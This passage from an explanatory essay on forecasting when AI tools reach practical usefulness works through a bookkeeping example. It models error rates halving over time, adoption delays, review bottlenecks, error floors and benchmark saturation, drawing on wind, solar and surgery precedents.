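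Wind power experts erred in the same direction. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that costs fell far faster in the five years after a 2015 survey than the surveyed experts had expected. Experts in a 2020 survey predicted future costs 50 percent lower than the earlier group had. Much of that revision came from the fall they had just seen, and the faster rate of decline affected their forecasts only after it had lowered actual costs.

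Trends can fail too. Solar prices rose slightly in early 2021 because polysilicon, a key material, had become very expensive, and the energy researcher Gambhir told Quartz that prices might stop falling. Extrapolation also requires past data, and CMCC points out that experts are often the only source for a new technology that has none. In the forecasting tournament that included questions about AI, the typical forecaster did not beat a simple trend either. So where good data exist, an expert needs a definite reason to depart from the trend, as the geothermal drillers had.

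### A combined estimate

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, attribute much of the disagreement about AI to people forecasting different things, such as technical capability and actual use. A forecaster can rely on practitioners for how well the technology works now and how well it must work, on trend data for how fast it is improving, and on adoption records from similar trades for the delay between capability and use.

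Suppose a program assigns a firm's invoices to the right accounts. A bookkeeper checks a few hundred of its answers and finds 30 percent wrong. From what auditors and clients send back, she knows that the firm can tolerate 3 percent. Tests of successive versions on similar work show errors halving every nine months. If e is the present error rate, r the required one and h the time in which errors halve, the time to reach the standard is

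t = h × log₂(e / r)

Errors have to fall tenfold, which takes about 3.3 halvings. At nine months each, that is about 30 months.

| Change to the example | Months to the standard |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| The program's errors are 15%, not 30% | 21 |
| The firm can tolerate 10%, not 3% | 14 |
| The firm can tolerate only 1% | 44 |
| Errors halve every 6 months | 20 |
| Errors halve every 18 months | 60 |

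A mistake about the rate moves the date further than an equal mistake about the level, as with the crossing point, so the rate should come from data.

The required standard is hard to obtain because a practitioner may give her own instead of the customer's. Translators learned that clients would accept lower quality than they themselves would. It is more useful to ask practitioners which mistakes lead customers to return the work, and what those mistakes cost. Epoch AI's staff did something like this with their own work. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard the organisation sets for its employees, although two of them topped its index of AI capabilities. An index can show which model is ahead and how fast scores are rising, but someone who does the work has to judge what score is good enough.

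To estimate the rate of improvement, a forecaster needs results from the same test on several versions of a model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave every participant a model, which avoids the problem of developers refusing to work without AI. Participants spent eight hours speeding up a program that adjusts AI models, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered only one task, but repeating it with each new model would produce a series of comparable measurements, which practitioners' impressions cannot provide.

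The thirty-month forecast covers only capability. If bookkeeping firms then took up the program as quickly as American surgeons took up keyhole surgery, 80 percent of them would be using it about five and a half years from now. With the average parameter values for the Bass model, they would reach 80 percent about twelve and a half years from now. Some firms would hold out for much longer. *The Shock of the Old* has a photograph of a farmer in Washington state harvesting wheat with 20 mules in 1941, some 25 years after tractors began to displace animals in parts of the country.

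Firms might also start using the program early and have a person check its work, but then the checking can hold up the work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI tools raised coding productivity, but software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, reviewers took longer and sent more changes back for revision. At the bookkeeper's 3 percent error rate, a batch of 1,000 invoices contains 30 mistakes, and somebody may have to read all 1,000 to find them.

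### What would break the estimate

The formula assumes that errors can keep halving until they reach zero. If 2 percent of invoices are so badly written that no program could classify them, only the other 28 points of the error rate can shrink, and the program needs 43 months to reach 3 percent. If 3 percent are that bad, it never reaches 3 percent. Early data would hardly reveal this floor, just as the start of an S-curve does not show its limit. After 18 months, the error rate would be 7.5 percent without a floor and 9 percent with a floor of 2 percent.

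The bookkeeper may also find it harder to check progress as the program improves. If the program gets 30 percent of invoices wrong, a trial of 20 would turn up about six mistakes. At 3 percent, she would see none more than half the time, and could easily conclude that the program was perfect. A surgeon in 1990 had the same difficulty with bile duct injuries. When the program is near the required standard, the bookkeeper needs hundreds of graded cases to check it, preferably from several firms.

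The measured series may not describe her work. Suppose that closing a month's accounts takes ten steps, and any one mistake spoils the result. If the error rate at each step is 3 percent, about 26 percent of the accounts would be wrong. For 97 percent of them to be right, the error rate at each step must fall to about 0.3 percent, which takes 60 months instead of 30. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence on Anthropic's faster progress came from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may come at a different pace.

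Benchmarks also become less informative over time. Sarma and colleagues write that leading AI benchmarks often reach their maximum scores within two years of release, and that some models have seen the questions in training. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. When scores level off, forecasters can't tell from the scores alone whether progress has stopped or the test has become too easy.

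The rate can change. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year, according to Lorica. If the halving time fell from nine months to four and a half after the first year, the program would reach the standard after 21 months. If the halving time instead doubled to 18 months, for example because computing power became scarce, the program would take 48 months.

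The forecaster can find out which of these is happening by writing down what the estimate implies and checking it later. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting triggers for reassessment and tying them to things people can observe. In the example, the error rate should be 15 percent after nine months. If the bookkeeper checks 200 new invoices then and finds 40 wrong, the halving time looks more like 15 months, and errors would reach the standard 51 months from the start. If she finds 20 wrong, the halving time looks more like six months, and errors would reach the standard in less than a year.
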